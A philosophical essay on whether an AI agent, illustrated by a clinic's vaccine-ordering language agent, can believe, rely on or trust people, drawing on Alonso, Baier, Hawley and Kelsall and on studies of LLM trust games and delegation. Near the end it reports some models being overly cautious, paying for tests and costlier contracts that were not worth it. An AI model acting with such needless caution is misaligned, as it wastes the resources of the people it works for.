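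Nothing in the clinic suggests that the model secretly represents a different number of vials when it answers "twelve". Some traits can be faked, as when a coward plays a brave man, but an actress can't play a stock-keeper whose orders are right all year unless she keeps track of the stock. Even if she does this as part of a role, the belief about the vials is hers rather than the character's. The same could be true of the model, although its "worry" about running out may be only an act.

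This won't satisfy a structuralist. The actress can keep track of the vials because she has a human mind, which she has whether or not she is acting. If the model lacks the right mechanism, neither the character nor the player believes anything, and the model "role-plays" only in a figurative sense.

### Looking for the role or the mechanism

A functionalist can begin with the role that belief plays and use it to determine which parts of the system matter. Derek Shiller, whose distinction Beckmann and Butlin adopt, calls this a patterns-first approach. Someone taking a systems-first approach would begin with a piece of hardware and ask whether it is organised in the right way. They would find no good candidate, because no machine corresponds to one conversation.

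When a count has to last until tomorrow, the pattern involves the whole agent, including its notes, which supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that the believer is the language agent rather than the model inside it. At noon, however, the two conversations act on different counts. If they will soon share their notes, we can think of them as parts of one agent that hasn't yet put its information together, just as Lewis hadn't put together his information about the streets. If they never share anything, a functionalist should count two believers. The weights enable both conversations to treat vaccine as something that must stay cold, but they don't answer questions or order anything unless someone runs them.

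A structuralist looks for the right mechanism, and where she finds it depends on the kind of similarity she requires. If she requires similar material, she has to examine the machine in the data centre, which also runs strangers' conversations. If she requires similar processing, she will look at the running network, not the stored file, which doesn't work like anything in a brain. A follower of Millikan will look at the weights, because training shaped them once for every conversation and gave their states whatever functions they have. But the weights never contain the count of vials. The structuralist may therefore find the mechanism in one place and the role of the belief in another, and conclude that nothing in the clinic believes that twelve vials remain.

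She could instead treat the network as the part of the agent that produces its beliefs, as the brain is in the nurse. But the nurse can't swap her brain for another and keep her memories, whereas the clinic could install a different company's model tonight and leave the notes as they are. The agent would give the doctor the same count in the morning. A functionalist could say that the agent's belief had survived the change, while a structuralist could say that a new mechanism had read an old note.

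## Reliance as an attitude distinct from belief

People often rely on things they don't believe. Someone cut off by the tide may rely on a rope to hold her even though she expects it to snap, because it is her only way out. So even if the clinic agent has no belief about the vials, it might still rely on there being twelve when it decides not to order more. Whether it can do so depends on what reliance is. Some philosophers think it is a state of mind, and others think it is something one does.

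### Alonso's account

In *What is reliance?*, Alonso (2014) argues that reliance is a cognitive attitude, like belief and unlike desire, and that it has its own aim, which is to guide thought and action in a way that is sensible given one's ends.

*Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants to climb down a rock and wonders whether a piece of rope will hold her weight. If she relies on the rope, she will decide to climb, think about how to do it and make her first moves, all on the premise that the rope will hold. A belief that it will hold could guide her in the same way, but the belief is correct if the rope will hold, while her reliance is correct if it guides her in a way that serves her ends.

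Relying on the rope gets the climber down only if it holds, so in her case truth and usefulness usually coincide. But a mathematician can usefully assume something in order to show that it leads to a contradiction, even if she already thinks it is false. Alonso counts this as reliance too.

He gives these conditions for being justified in relying on a claim:

1. The person has a relevant end.
2. She has good reasons for believing that relying on the claim is a means to that end.
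3. If relying on the claim will help only if the claim is true, she lacks sufficient evidence that it is false.

The climber needs enough evidence that the rope will hold to be justified in believing that it will. To rely on it, she only needs to lack sufficient evidence that it won't, and Alonso suspects that even this may be too strict and that any credence above zero may be enough. She can also decide to rely on the rope because it is getting dark, but that can't make her believe that the rope is strong.

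Alonso uses the theory to explain how we plan when we are unsure. In his example, he intends to spend the weekend in Chicago, then hears that airline workers may strike. He now believes neither that he will get there nor that he won't. He can still rely on being in Chicago by Saturday and buy a ticket for that day's basketball game.

He also makes the stronger claim that even when we believe something, reliance replaces the belief as soon as the belief begins to guide our plans. This is harder to accept. When the nurse plans her morning around the twelve vials she has just counted, nothing seems to replace her belief, and it is simpler to say that the belief itself guides her. But a weaker point still holds, and it affects the evidence in earlier sections. The agent's decision to order nothing shows that it took the figure of twelve as a premise, which it could do whether or not it believed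 that figure.

### Acceptance in a context

The philosopher Michael Bratman had already distinguished belief from a similar attitude, acceptance. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept a claim in one context that they would reasonably not accept in another. Suppose the clinic's manager tells the agent to book appointments as if only ten vials remained, in case somebody drops a couple. While booking, the agent accepts that there are ten, but when the doctor asks about the stock, it answers "twelve".

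Alonso mentions a real example from basketball. Coaches often teach players to assume that every shot will miss, so that they get into position for the rebound. A player can assume this even when the shooter is a teammate who rarely misses.

Reliance and acceptance are close enough that Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, treats Alonso's theory as a version of the view that reliance is acceptance. But they aren't identical. Bratman says that acceptance is more than mere supposition, whereas Alonso's mathematician relies on something that she only supposes. Kirton also thinks that relying on a claim requires something to depend on whether it is true, while accepting it does not. The appointments example makes this plausible. The agent accepts that there are ten vials, but its bookings will work just as well if there are twelve, so it would be odd to say that it relies on there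 being exactly ten rather than at least ten.

### Reliance as action

Marušić (2017), in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, asks how trust can involve reliance, as many philosophers say it does, when we rely on people because it seems worthwhile but don't trust them for that sort of reason. His solution is that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in a kind of belief and can be our ground for relying. This explains why we can rely on people for practical reasons, since we can act for such reasons. But Alonso, who treats reliance as a state of mind, can explain this too, because intentions are states of mind and people often form them for practical reasons.

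Kirton, who also takes reliance to be an activity, argues from language. Disbelieving a claim is more than not believing it, and distrusting a person is more than not trusting him, but there is no such thing as "disrelying". If Angela isn't relying on Boris to feed her cat, there is just something she isn't doing. The contrast is real, but it can't show that reliance is an activity, because intention is an attitude and there is no such thing as "disintending" either.

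Kirton's example is a better test. Someone is trapped at the foot of a cliff as the tide comes in, and a friend lowers a flimsy-looking rope. Suppose she thinks that the rope has a 30 per cent chance of holding and that she will drown if she stays, so she climbs. If reliance is action, she relies on the rope by climbing it. She also relies on it by Alonso's account, since she uses the premise that it will hold to work out where to put her feet. Whether she is justified depends on which version of his third condition we use. She may well fail the version that requires her not to have sufficient evidence for believing that the rope will break, but she meets the version that requires her credence that it will hold to be above zero.

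Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, also uses "rely" mainly for actions, but only for those based on a belief held with a confidence clearly above 0.5. By that definition, she isn't relying on the rope even while she hangs from it. He was writing about reliance on other people, though he says relying on a bridge or a clock is not very different. The confidence requirement seems mistaken, and someone who thinks reliance is action doesn't need it.

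The two views give different answers when planning and acting come apart.

| Case | If reliance is an attitude | If reliance is action |
|---|---|---|
| She has planned her whole descent on the premise that the rope will hold, but hasn't touched it | She already relies on it | She doesn't rely on it yet |
| She slips and grabs the rope without thinking | She probably doesn't rely on it | She relies on it |
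| She hangs from the rope but plans every move as if it were about to break | She doesn't rely on its holding | She relies on it |

Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether reliance is an attitude or a way of acting. If a friend cancels a lift the night before a journey, the traveller may complain "I was relying on you", although she hasn't set off yet. That seems to suggest reliance is an attitude, but she may already have acted on the promise by not booking a taxi. On the other hand, it would be strange to tell the woman who grabbed the rope that she never relied on it. Perhaps we use one word for both the attitude and the action because they usually occur together.

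### When to count again

The agent has more reason to ask for a recount during an outbreak than in a quiet week, and a calculation shows when that reason is strong enough. Suppose the nurse's count is right with probability 0.9. A recount is always right and takes 1 unit of staff time. A wrong count wastes 5 units in a quiet week and 20 during an outbreak.

| | Quiet week | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
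| Probability that the count is right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of an error | 5 | 20 |
| Average cost of relying on the count | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Cost of a recount | 1 | 1 |
| Sensible choice | Rely | Recount |

In general, relying on the count has a lower expected loss than recounting when (1 − *p*)*E* is less than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the count is right, *E* is the loss from an error and *c* is the loss from a recount. With these numbers, the agent should rely on the count if the loss from an error is less than 10. During the outbreak, it would need a credence above 0.95 to skip the recount.

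As with Sam's two crossings, the credence is the same in both cases, so relying on the count is not just being confident of it. But the second verdict doesn't follow from Alonso's conditions alone. During the outbreak the agent still has an end, has reason to think that relying on the count will probably serve it, and lacks sufficient evidence that the count is wrong. The problem is that a recount would serve the end better. Alonso presents his conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so this comparison can be added to them.

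### Holding the matter settled

Alonso argues that we need reliance as a further attitude even if credence and costs already determine whether the agent should rely on the count. He says that credences and values may lead someone to rely on a claim, but that she then plans on the claim itself and not on a degree of confidence in it. He adds that people often make plans without the time or energy to work out the probabilities and values needed to calculate whether to rely on a claim.

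Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, discusses what it is for a question to be settled in someone's mind. He cites Gilbert Harman's observation that when we form an intention to do something, we stop considering whether to do it and take it for granted in later reasoning that we will. Harman thought this involved believing that we will do it. Alonso holds that reliance can settle the question in place of belief.

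Suppose the agent's plan for the week depends on ten facts like the count, each with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An agent that took every doubt into account would have to consider 1,024 combinations of true and false. Bratman suggested that we can plan conditionally, for example to go to the game if we reach Chicago and to cook at home if we don't. This works well for one doubt but badly for ten. The agent can instead treat all ten facts as settled, make one plan, and change it if something goes wrong.

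A sceptic could reply that the agent might do the calculation once, save the result and not revisit it, so that "reliance" is just a name for the saved result. Alonso could accept much of this, since he allows that reliance sometimes results from credences and values. A functionalist could say that the saved result is the attitude of reliance, however it came about, if it keeps the agent from reopening the question and serves as a premise in later plans.

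One could also identify this state with belief. Brian Weatherson (2024) says that taking something to be settled is what we might call believing it, although he makes exceptions for special cases such as high stakes. The woman at the foot of the cliff may be one of these cases. She plans her climb as though the rope will hold, but if her friend asked for her honest opinion, she would say it will probably snap. Unless we make an exception for her, we have to say she believes the rope will hold, even though that is not her honest opinion.

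#### Testing an agent for reliance

An experiment could look for a state that holds the count settled while the agent still doubts it:

1. Tell the agent that 90 of the nurse's last 100 counts were right, and give it the costs of an error and a recount. Ask how likely it is that twelve vials remain, and let it decide whether to recount.
2. Do this in separate conversations with error costs of 5 and 20. The stated probability should stay near 0.9 while the decision changes.
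3. In the quiet week, follow with tasks that depend on the count but don't mention any doubt about it, such as booking appointments and answering the supplier. The agent should plan on twelve each time without reopening the question.
4. Partway through, mention that a recount would now cost only 0.45, which is slightly less than the average cost of relying on the count. An agent that recalculates at every step will recount. One that holds the matter settled will probably carry on.
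5. Finally, report an outbreak. The agent should now reopen the question.

The tasks in step 3 would not be enough by themselves to show reliance. The agent's notes leave out the 0.9, so it might plan on twelve only because it no longer doubts the count. To find out, the experimenter could ask again how likely the count is to be right. An agent that relies on the count should still answer about 0.9. If it answers that the count is certain, it has come to treat a doubtful report as fact because of the omission, and it will have no reason to recount when the outbreak begins. Step 4 needs a similar check, since an agent that carries on may have failed to notice the new stakes.

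### What an AI system would need

If reliance is action, an AI system needs only the capacity to act. Kirton thinks fairly simple creatures can rely on things, because they can pursue goals without forming elaborate plans. The clinic agent pursues a goal when it sends an order or holds one back, so it could probably rely on things too.

The "capacity to act" that reliance requires must be more than the capacity to have effects, or a thermostat would rely on its sensor. Depending on something isn't enough for reliance either. Kirton criticises Matthew Smith's theory that, roughly, we rely on whatever our plans need to succeed and we don't intend to bring about ourselves. By this standard, someone driving to the library relies on her fuel injector even if she has never heard of one, which may be acceptable, but she also relies on her parents having met. The clinic agent's plans also depend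 on the power station and the invention of the vaccine, and we learn nothing about its mind from this. If acting requires an intention made up of beliefs and desires, as Davidson thought, we can't decide whether the agent relies on anything until we have decided whether it believes anything.

If reliance is an attitude, a functionalist will ask whether the agent has a state that plays the right role. That state must lead the agent to use the count as a premise, keep using it in later planning, and stop when the evidence or the consequences of a mistake change enough. An agent that passed the test above would have such a state. The plain stock-control program wouldn't, because it uses whatever number the clerk typed in and can't take the consequences of a mistake into account.

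A structuralist will ask how the agent keeps the question closed and whether people do it in a similar way. People rely on things partly because they can't keep recalculating, and a language agent has a similar reason, since its context window and reasoning time are limited. But the mechanisms may differ. The agent may keep the count settled only by reading the same sentence each time the model runs. Even if the agent passed the whole test, a structuralist could deny that it relied on the nurse's count if human planning turned out to work in some other way.

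An AI system could certainly take as a premise something that it doesn't believe, as the agent does when it books appointments for ten vials. But we would most naturally describe that agent as believing there are twelve. It is harder to say whether a system with no beliefs at all could rely on anything. Alonso's second condition for justified reliance mentions good reasons for believing, and it would be strange for something incapable of belief to have those. Such a system might still rely on things, though, without ever being justified in doing so.

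The answer also depends on why someone denies that the agent has beliefs. If she denies it because the agent feels no surprise when the count is wrong, she can still grant that the agent relies on the count, since Alonso's account doesn't require feelings. But if she denies it because a model trained on text has no states about vials, she must also deny that the agent has the attitude of reliance, since relying on there being twelve vials requires a state about vials too.

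### Relying on each other

Whether AI systems can rely on people also affects whether the two can act together. Two friends who walk down Fifth Avenue together may move exactly like two strangers who happen to walk side by side at the same pace. Most philosophers think the friends differ from the strangers in having a shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. Bratman explains it in terms of the friends' individual intentions, and thinks obligations between them are usual but not essential. Margaret Gilbert compares it to a promise, so on her view obligations are essential.

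In *A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention*, Alonso (2016) thinks that a shared intention involves individual attitudes, most importantly reliance, and that these attitudes normally both lead people to do their parts and create obligations between them. In basketball, for example, one player may intend to shoot only because he relies on a teammate to pass him the ball.

In the clinic, the nurse counts the vials each morning and relies on the agent to order more when necessary. The agent bases its orders on her count. If the agent can rely on her, they have part of what Alonso thinks a shared intention requires. If it can't, only the nurse is relying on the other, and she is closer to someone using a tool than someone working with a partner.

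It is easier to see how an agent could have the motivation in this arrangement than the obligations. Suppose the nurse stops ordering vaccine because the agent has said it will, and the agent then stops ordering it without warning. She has a complaint, but most people would direct it to the clinic or the company that built the agent. It is even less clear that she would wrong the agent by failing to count. Alonso holds that it is no accident that shared intentions both lead people to act and bind them to one another. If the nurse and the agent are led to act but not bound to one another, they may have something less than a shared intention.

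Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, argue that this could still be a genuine kind of joint action. They think philosophers exclude artificial systems too quickly by setting conditions that suit only adult humans. One such condition comes from Davidson, who holds that nothing can act intentionally without a large and coherent network of beliefs. To pour a cup of coffee intentionally, for example, someone must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a network. They also object that if creatures either have the full network or have no intentions at all, it is hard to see how a child could gradually move from one state to the other.

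The other condition, from Searle, is that a participant must have biological mental states. Strasser and Wilby reply that biological agency may be only one of several kinds. They propose a minimal kind of joint action, between using a tool and acting with another person, in which the machine meets weaker conditions than the human. The human can expect the machine to act rationally within the tasks it was designed for, without holding it morally responsible. This fits the nurse's position fairly well, though a language agent can often do sensible things that no designer specifically planned.

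Their argument removes some obstacles but doesn't show that any particular system takes part in joint action. The reply to Searle rests on the assumption that very different mechanisms can produce agency, which structuralists dispute. The evidence about infants won't persuade them, because infants have human brains. When the nurse's two-year-old helps her carry empty vaccine boxes to the bin, structuralists can say that the two are acting together, although the child understands much less about vaccines than the agent seems to.

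## Trust with the AI system as the truster

Most writing about trust and AI is about whether people can trust AI systems. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that they can't. Ryan accepts that we can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks trust also requires that the other party could betray us, and that we expect it to act from good will or because it ought to. AI systems have no feelings and can't answer for their actions, so on his view we can only rely on them. He also thinks that talk of trusting them diverts responsibility from the people who build and use them. Other philosophers use a wider concept of trust. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, holds that trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will let you down, so a climber can trust a rope. A wider concept would also make it easier to say that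 we distrust an AI system.

Ryan's objections don't apply when the nurse is the one being trusted, so the doubts are about the clinic agent's ability to trust. If the agent relies on her count, in Alonso's sense of using it as a premise for its plans, what more would the agent need to trust her?

### Good will, commitment and betrayal

Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper started much of the current debate, illustrated reliance without trust with a story about Immanuel Kant. His neighbours in Königsberg supposedly relied on his regular daily walk to tell the time. If he had stayed in bed one day, they might have been late, but he wouldn't have wronged them. Baier thought that we trust someone when we rely on her good will towards us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that, on this view, relying on someone to act selfishly isn't trust, even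 if we fully expect her to.

To trust the nurse in Baier's sense, the agent would have to consider both why she counts the vials and how often she is right. Suppose it learns that she counts carefully only because a permanent camera monitors her. Her counts will be as accurate as before, so an agent that relied only on her accuracy would change nothing. An agent that had relied on her good will would still use her counts, but it might become more careful about what it entrusted to her off camera.

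A language model can discuss motives like these, so it may be able to meet this part of the condition. It is harder to see how the nurse could have good will towards the agent. She may care about her patients but not about a computer program, and if nothing can go well or badly for the agent, it isn't clear what wishing it well would mean. One could say that the agent relies on her good will towards the patients, as a solicitor might rely on someone's good will towards a client. This goes beyond Baier's account, but seems a natural extension of it.

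Katherine Hawley thought that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. The trusted person's motives don't matter. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch because he misjudges portions, and you come to rely on his leftovers. You aren't trusting him to feed you, because he never committed to doing so. To distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to meet it.

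Hawley's commitments needn't be explicit promises. Someone who answers a question normally commits herself to answering truthfully, so the nurse takes on a commitment whenever she tells the agent how many vials there are. This makes Hawley's account fairly easy for the agent to satisfy. Its notes might record that the nurse has agreed to count the vials every morning. If no count arrived, it would ask her for one, but not a visitor who had once mentioned the number. A functionalist who already grants that the agent has beliefs about vials has little reason to deny that it can have one about the nurse's commitment, while a structuralist who denies the first belief will deny the second for the same reason.

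Richard Holton described trust as reliance from a "participant stance", in which we treat someone as a person who is answerable to us and are ready to feel betrayed if she lets us down. He didn't think trust requires believing that she will do what we trust her to do. In one of his examples, players take turns falling backwards for the others to catch. A nervous player may decide to trust the others and let himself fall without believing that they will catch him. Holton's account therefore requires less of the agent's beliefs than Hawley's does, but more of its emotions.

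### Trust without reliance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance. Kelsall keeps Hawley's idea of commitment but rejects this assumption. In his example, Sarah needs someone to feed her cat. She thinks Tom and Anna would both do it well, and asks Tom because he lives on her street. If trust were a kind of reliance, she would trust Tom but not Anna, yet she seems to trust both. Kelsall concludes that to trust someone is to believe that, if you relied on them to keep a commitment, they would keep it. He also borrows Holton and Jacopo Domenicucci's observation that it makes sense to say "I trust you, so you can look after the cat", but not "I rely on you, so you can look after the cat". This suggests that trust comes before reliance and is a reason for it.

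The main objection is that people sometimes seem to trust without this belief. Kelsall describes Sam, whose wife has had an affair. Sam wants to save the marriage, so he stops himself from checking up on her, though he still doubts that she will be faithful. The philosopher Victoria McGeer regards reliance despite such doubts as an especially substantial kind of trust. Kelsall answers that Sam is only acting as if he trusted his wife, hoping that he will again. On McGeer's view, Sam's trust would be greatest just after the affair, when he doubts her most. Kelsall also cites interviews in which people whose partners had been unfaithful judged how far their trust had recovered by how strongly they still wanted to check their partner's phone or whereabouts.

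This disagreement affects what we can learn from an agent's checks. Suppose the clinic requires a second person to confirm every count. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Baier's view that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. Kelsall describes a regulator that must inspect three organisations equally closely, although it thinks only one is untrustworthy, and he says that it trusts the other two. By the same reasoning, the agent could trust the nurse while someone checks her count, provided it believed that she would have counted properly even without the check. It could also skip a check without trusting her, as Sam does.

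In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, Marušić also takes trust to be a belief, but one that we must hold from the participant stance. An agent that only predicted that the nurse would count correctly would not meet this condition. It would also have to regard her as someone who owed it a correct count.

### Goals, beliefs and probabilities

Computer scientists needed an account of trust that an artificial truster could satisfy. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone built one from goals and beliefs. Roughly, the agent trusts the nurse to count the vials if it has the goal of keeping the clinic supplied, depends on her count to achieve this, and believes that she is able and disposed to do so. Other researchers have since expressed similar conditions in formal logic. In *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker treat an AI system's trust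 in its human teammates as a means of coordination.

These conditions are useful for deciding who should do which job, but a burglar could meet them. He wants to get into an empty house, depends on the owner leaving at eight, and believes that she can and will leave then. Few people would say that he trusts her. Hawley can explain why, since the owner has no commitment to the burglar to leave. The clinic agent would meet Castelfranchi and Falcone's conditions if it had the relevant goals and beliefs, but those conditions don't distinguish its attitude to the nurse from the burglar's attitude to the owner.

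Saleh Afroogh asks whether intelligent robots can trust humans. His theory, in *A probabilistic theory of trust concerning artificial intelligence* (2022), explains trust by conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. It covers people's trust in AI systems and an AI system's trust in humans, other AI systems, and objects, which can include data, theories and even thoughts. Afroogh argues that existing theories can't account for all these cases, and he intends his own as a theory of trust, not mere reliance.

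Suppose that when the clinic's nurse reports twelve vials, the probability that twelve remain is 0.95, and that a sensor in the refrigerator is equally accurate. If trust were only this probability, the agent would trust the nurse and the sensor equally. But the probability seems to describe confidence, which we can have in anything predictable, rather than trust.

A theory based on conditional probabilities can do better than this because it can include more than one condition. Imagine two nurses whose counts are each right 95 per cent of the time. The first is equally accurate whether or not anyone will check. The second is right 99 per cent of the time when someone will check, which happens nine times in ten, but only 59 per cent of the time when nobody will. Her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. The agent can distinguish the two by comparing how likely each nurse's count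 is to be right given that nobody will check it. This probability captures part of what we mean by integrity.

Afroogh's theory still leaves out what the nurse owes the agent. A sensor, like the nurse, might become less accurate when nobody inspects it, but the agent would have no complaint against the sensor. The theory therefore describes a well-informed kind of confidence. Someone who thinks trust requires nothing more can accept it as a theory of trust, and a functionalist can use it to define a role that even a simple program could fill. Baier, Holton and Hawley would all say that the theory omits what distinguishes trust from reliance.

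### Trust games

Economists often measure trust by how much money people will risk on one another. In the standard trust game, the first player receives $10 and may send some of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player may return some of it. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022) describes an early experiment with a language model. Johnson and Obradovich worried that a model might misreport its trust because it had nothing to lose, so they devised a way to give it real incentives without altering it. The model chose to trust a human more often when the incentives were real than when they were hypothetical. However, the size of the stakes seemed to make no difference, which is odd for a truster that cares about losing.

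In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and several weaker models play six games of this kind. The models played as 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background, and wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier experiments on people.

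| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent when the other player can return money | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Average amount sent when the other player can't | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Proportion who take a gamble that depends on another person | 54% | 72% |
| Proportion who take a gamble with the same odds that depends on chance | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's trust closely resembles that of humans, but the first two rows suggest more caution. When the other player can't return anything, the money is a gift, so only the extra amount sent in the trust game can reflect an expectation of getting some back. People sent $2.40 more in the trust game, while GPT-4 sent only $0.60 more, so GPT-4 would have given away most of the money anyway. The gambles are better evidence of a resemblance, since both GPT-4 and people were much more willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

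The researchers also told the models either that they needed to trust the other player or that they must not. GPT-4 sent more when told to trust and less when told not to, while most of the other models followed only the instruction not to trust. If trust is a belief, as Kelsall and Marušić think, nobody can adopt it just because someone tells them to. In that case, the instructions must have changed how far the models relied on the other player, or how they played their roles.

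Xie and colleagues asked each model to act as a particular person to find out whether models could stand in for people in social science, so their results are best read as predictions of what such people would do. Functionalists would want to know whether the same pattern appears when the model acts for itself and has something to lose. A structuralist can accept that the model predicts people well and still deny that it trusts anyone, just as Da Pelo and colleagues do not infer human-like mechanisms from Centaur's predictions. A model newer than GPT-4 would raise the same problem if it acted as the same people.

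### Advice about whom to trust

Psychologists often explain trust by three qualities that the truster sees in someone: competence, benevolence and integrity. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Google respond to these qualities. Each model read about a senior manager, someone who wanted a loan for a business, the founder of a charity, a trip instructor or a babysitter. The descriptions made each quality high or low and varied the person's sex, age and religion, which gave 144 versions of each scenario. The procedure had three steps:

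1. The model read a description and gave a general opinion, for example about the user's decision to leave a child with this babysitter.
2. It gave a number that measured trust, such as the size of a loan or the hours of babysitting. For the manager, this was a score on a questionnaire.
3. It rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity.

Lerman and Dover ran each model on each version twelve times, for 43,200 runs in all. They also gave a selection of the versions to 1,000 people, about 200 for each scenario.

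Both the models and the people distinguished high from low levels of each quality, but the models did so more sharply. On average, the models rated the manager's competence 3.58 points higher when the researchers made it high instead of low, while people rated it 1.57 points higher. GPT-5's ratings of competence also correlated more strongly with its judgments of how long the babysitter should stay (0.825) than people's ratings did with theirs (0.478).

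The models also kept the three qualities more separate than people did. People who thought the manager was competent tended to think he was honest too, with a correlation of 0.541. For GPT-5, the correlation was only 0.130. Some of the models' decisions depended on factors that should have been irrelevant, such as gender. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman.

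Part of the difference in consistency may come from the study's design. Each person answered once, so the human results include differences between people, while the model results come from repeated runs of the same five models. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that the correlations could have been inflated because the models rated the three qualities in the same conversation in which they made their decisions.

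They call what they measured "emulated trust", which is reasonably cautious. The model has no child to leave with the babysitter and no money to lend. It is advising a user, so the experiment measures its judgement of whether the user should rely on a person. On Kelsall's account, this comes close to trust, because the model seems to believe that the person would come through if someone relied on her. But Kelsall's truster has a belief about what would happen if the truster relied on the person. The clinic agent could have such a belief about the nurse, since its own plans depend on her count.

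A functionalist can take the results as evidence that models respond to the usual grounds for trust, including the kindness that matters to Baier. A structuralist can point out that the models separate the three qualities more than people do, which suggests that they form their judgements differently. But she would still have to explain why the human tendency to blur these qualities should be part of trust, when it looks more like a common mistake.

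### Choosing when to check

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang 2026) has a language model work with an unreliable partner in 324 scenarios of three consecutive decisions each. At each decision, the model can delegate a job to the partner, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The instructions give the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost over the whole scenario.

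In 15 of the scenarios, the best first choice has a slightly higher immediate cost but gives the model useful information about its partner. For example, the model can reserve the routes that two advisers suggest, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or use only one adviser's route, at 1.860. If it reserves both and one works, it may not learn which adviser was right. Reserving both therefore has a higher expected total cost, 9.282 compared with 8.681 for using one.

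| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three decisions correct | Best first choice in the 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

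Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but were too cautious throughout. In one scenario, the cheapest policy is to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeds and switch to one that pays for performance after the partner fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. Gemini also paid for tests in 26 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the price, and Sonnet did so in 29. In one case, all the models except GPT-5.6 Sol paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their later expected costs by only 0.046.

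For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models exactly how reliable each partner was likely to be, given the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones, so each made only one fewer mistake overall. A model can evidently be told how confident to be in its partner and still rely on it too much or too little. This counts against treating confidence as the whole of trust or of reliance.

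Despite its title, the paper measures reliance, because success depends on probabilities and costs, whether or not the model regards its partner as owing it anything. For a functionalist who considers reliance a practical skill, GPT-5.6 Sol's results are strong evidence that it can rely on a partner sensibly, at least when the rules are explicit. They don't show whether it holds a question settled in Alonso's sense, since it could have calculated each decision afresh. A structuralist can reply, as with the risk calculator, that the program that worked out the correct answers would get every decision right without trusting anyone.

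### Whether an agent can be open to betrayal

Suppose the nurse reports twelve vials without opening the refrigerator, and there are only two. When the agent finds out, it checks every count she reports for the next year. Is this enough to show that it trusted her and that she betrayed it?

A lasting change in how the agent treats her can't be enough to show that it trusted her, because an email program can permanently block a sender after one suspicious message. The agent might only have revised its prediction of what she will do. Someone who makes up one count may make up another, so checking her work would be sensible even if the agent had never trusted her.

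Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied how models respond when a partner lets them down. In her game, four agents are locked in a room, and each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. They escape if one of them gives the complete password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent who gives it, but if nobody tries in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three agents run the model Chen is testing, and the fourth follows a script so that she can decide when it makes mistakes.

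Chen compared six models with versions that had no memory of earlier games, and measured trust by how much the number of checks fell.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable partner | With memory, after the partner failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
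| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

These figures count checks on the whole team. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7 per cent without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure rose from 3 to 28 per cent. Opus and Sonnet didn't single out the partner that had failed after one failure, but they did after two in a row. Two failures further apart had less effect, even though the second was more recent. Chen suggests this is because the agents carry a written summary from game to game, and two failures together are easier to sum up as "unreliable". If so, the pattern reflects how the agents remember and isn't a sign of resentment.

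In some runs the partner failed twice at the start, and in others it failed twice after three reliable games. Near the end of the runs with later failures, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at the partner. This looks more like a response to betrayal, as people might react if someone let them down after winning their trust. But the later failures were also more recent, which may explain the difference, and Opus showed the opposite pattern. With only ten runs of each kind, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

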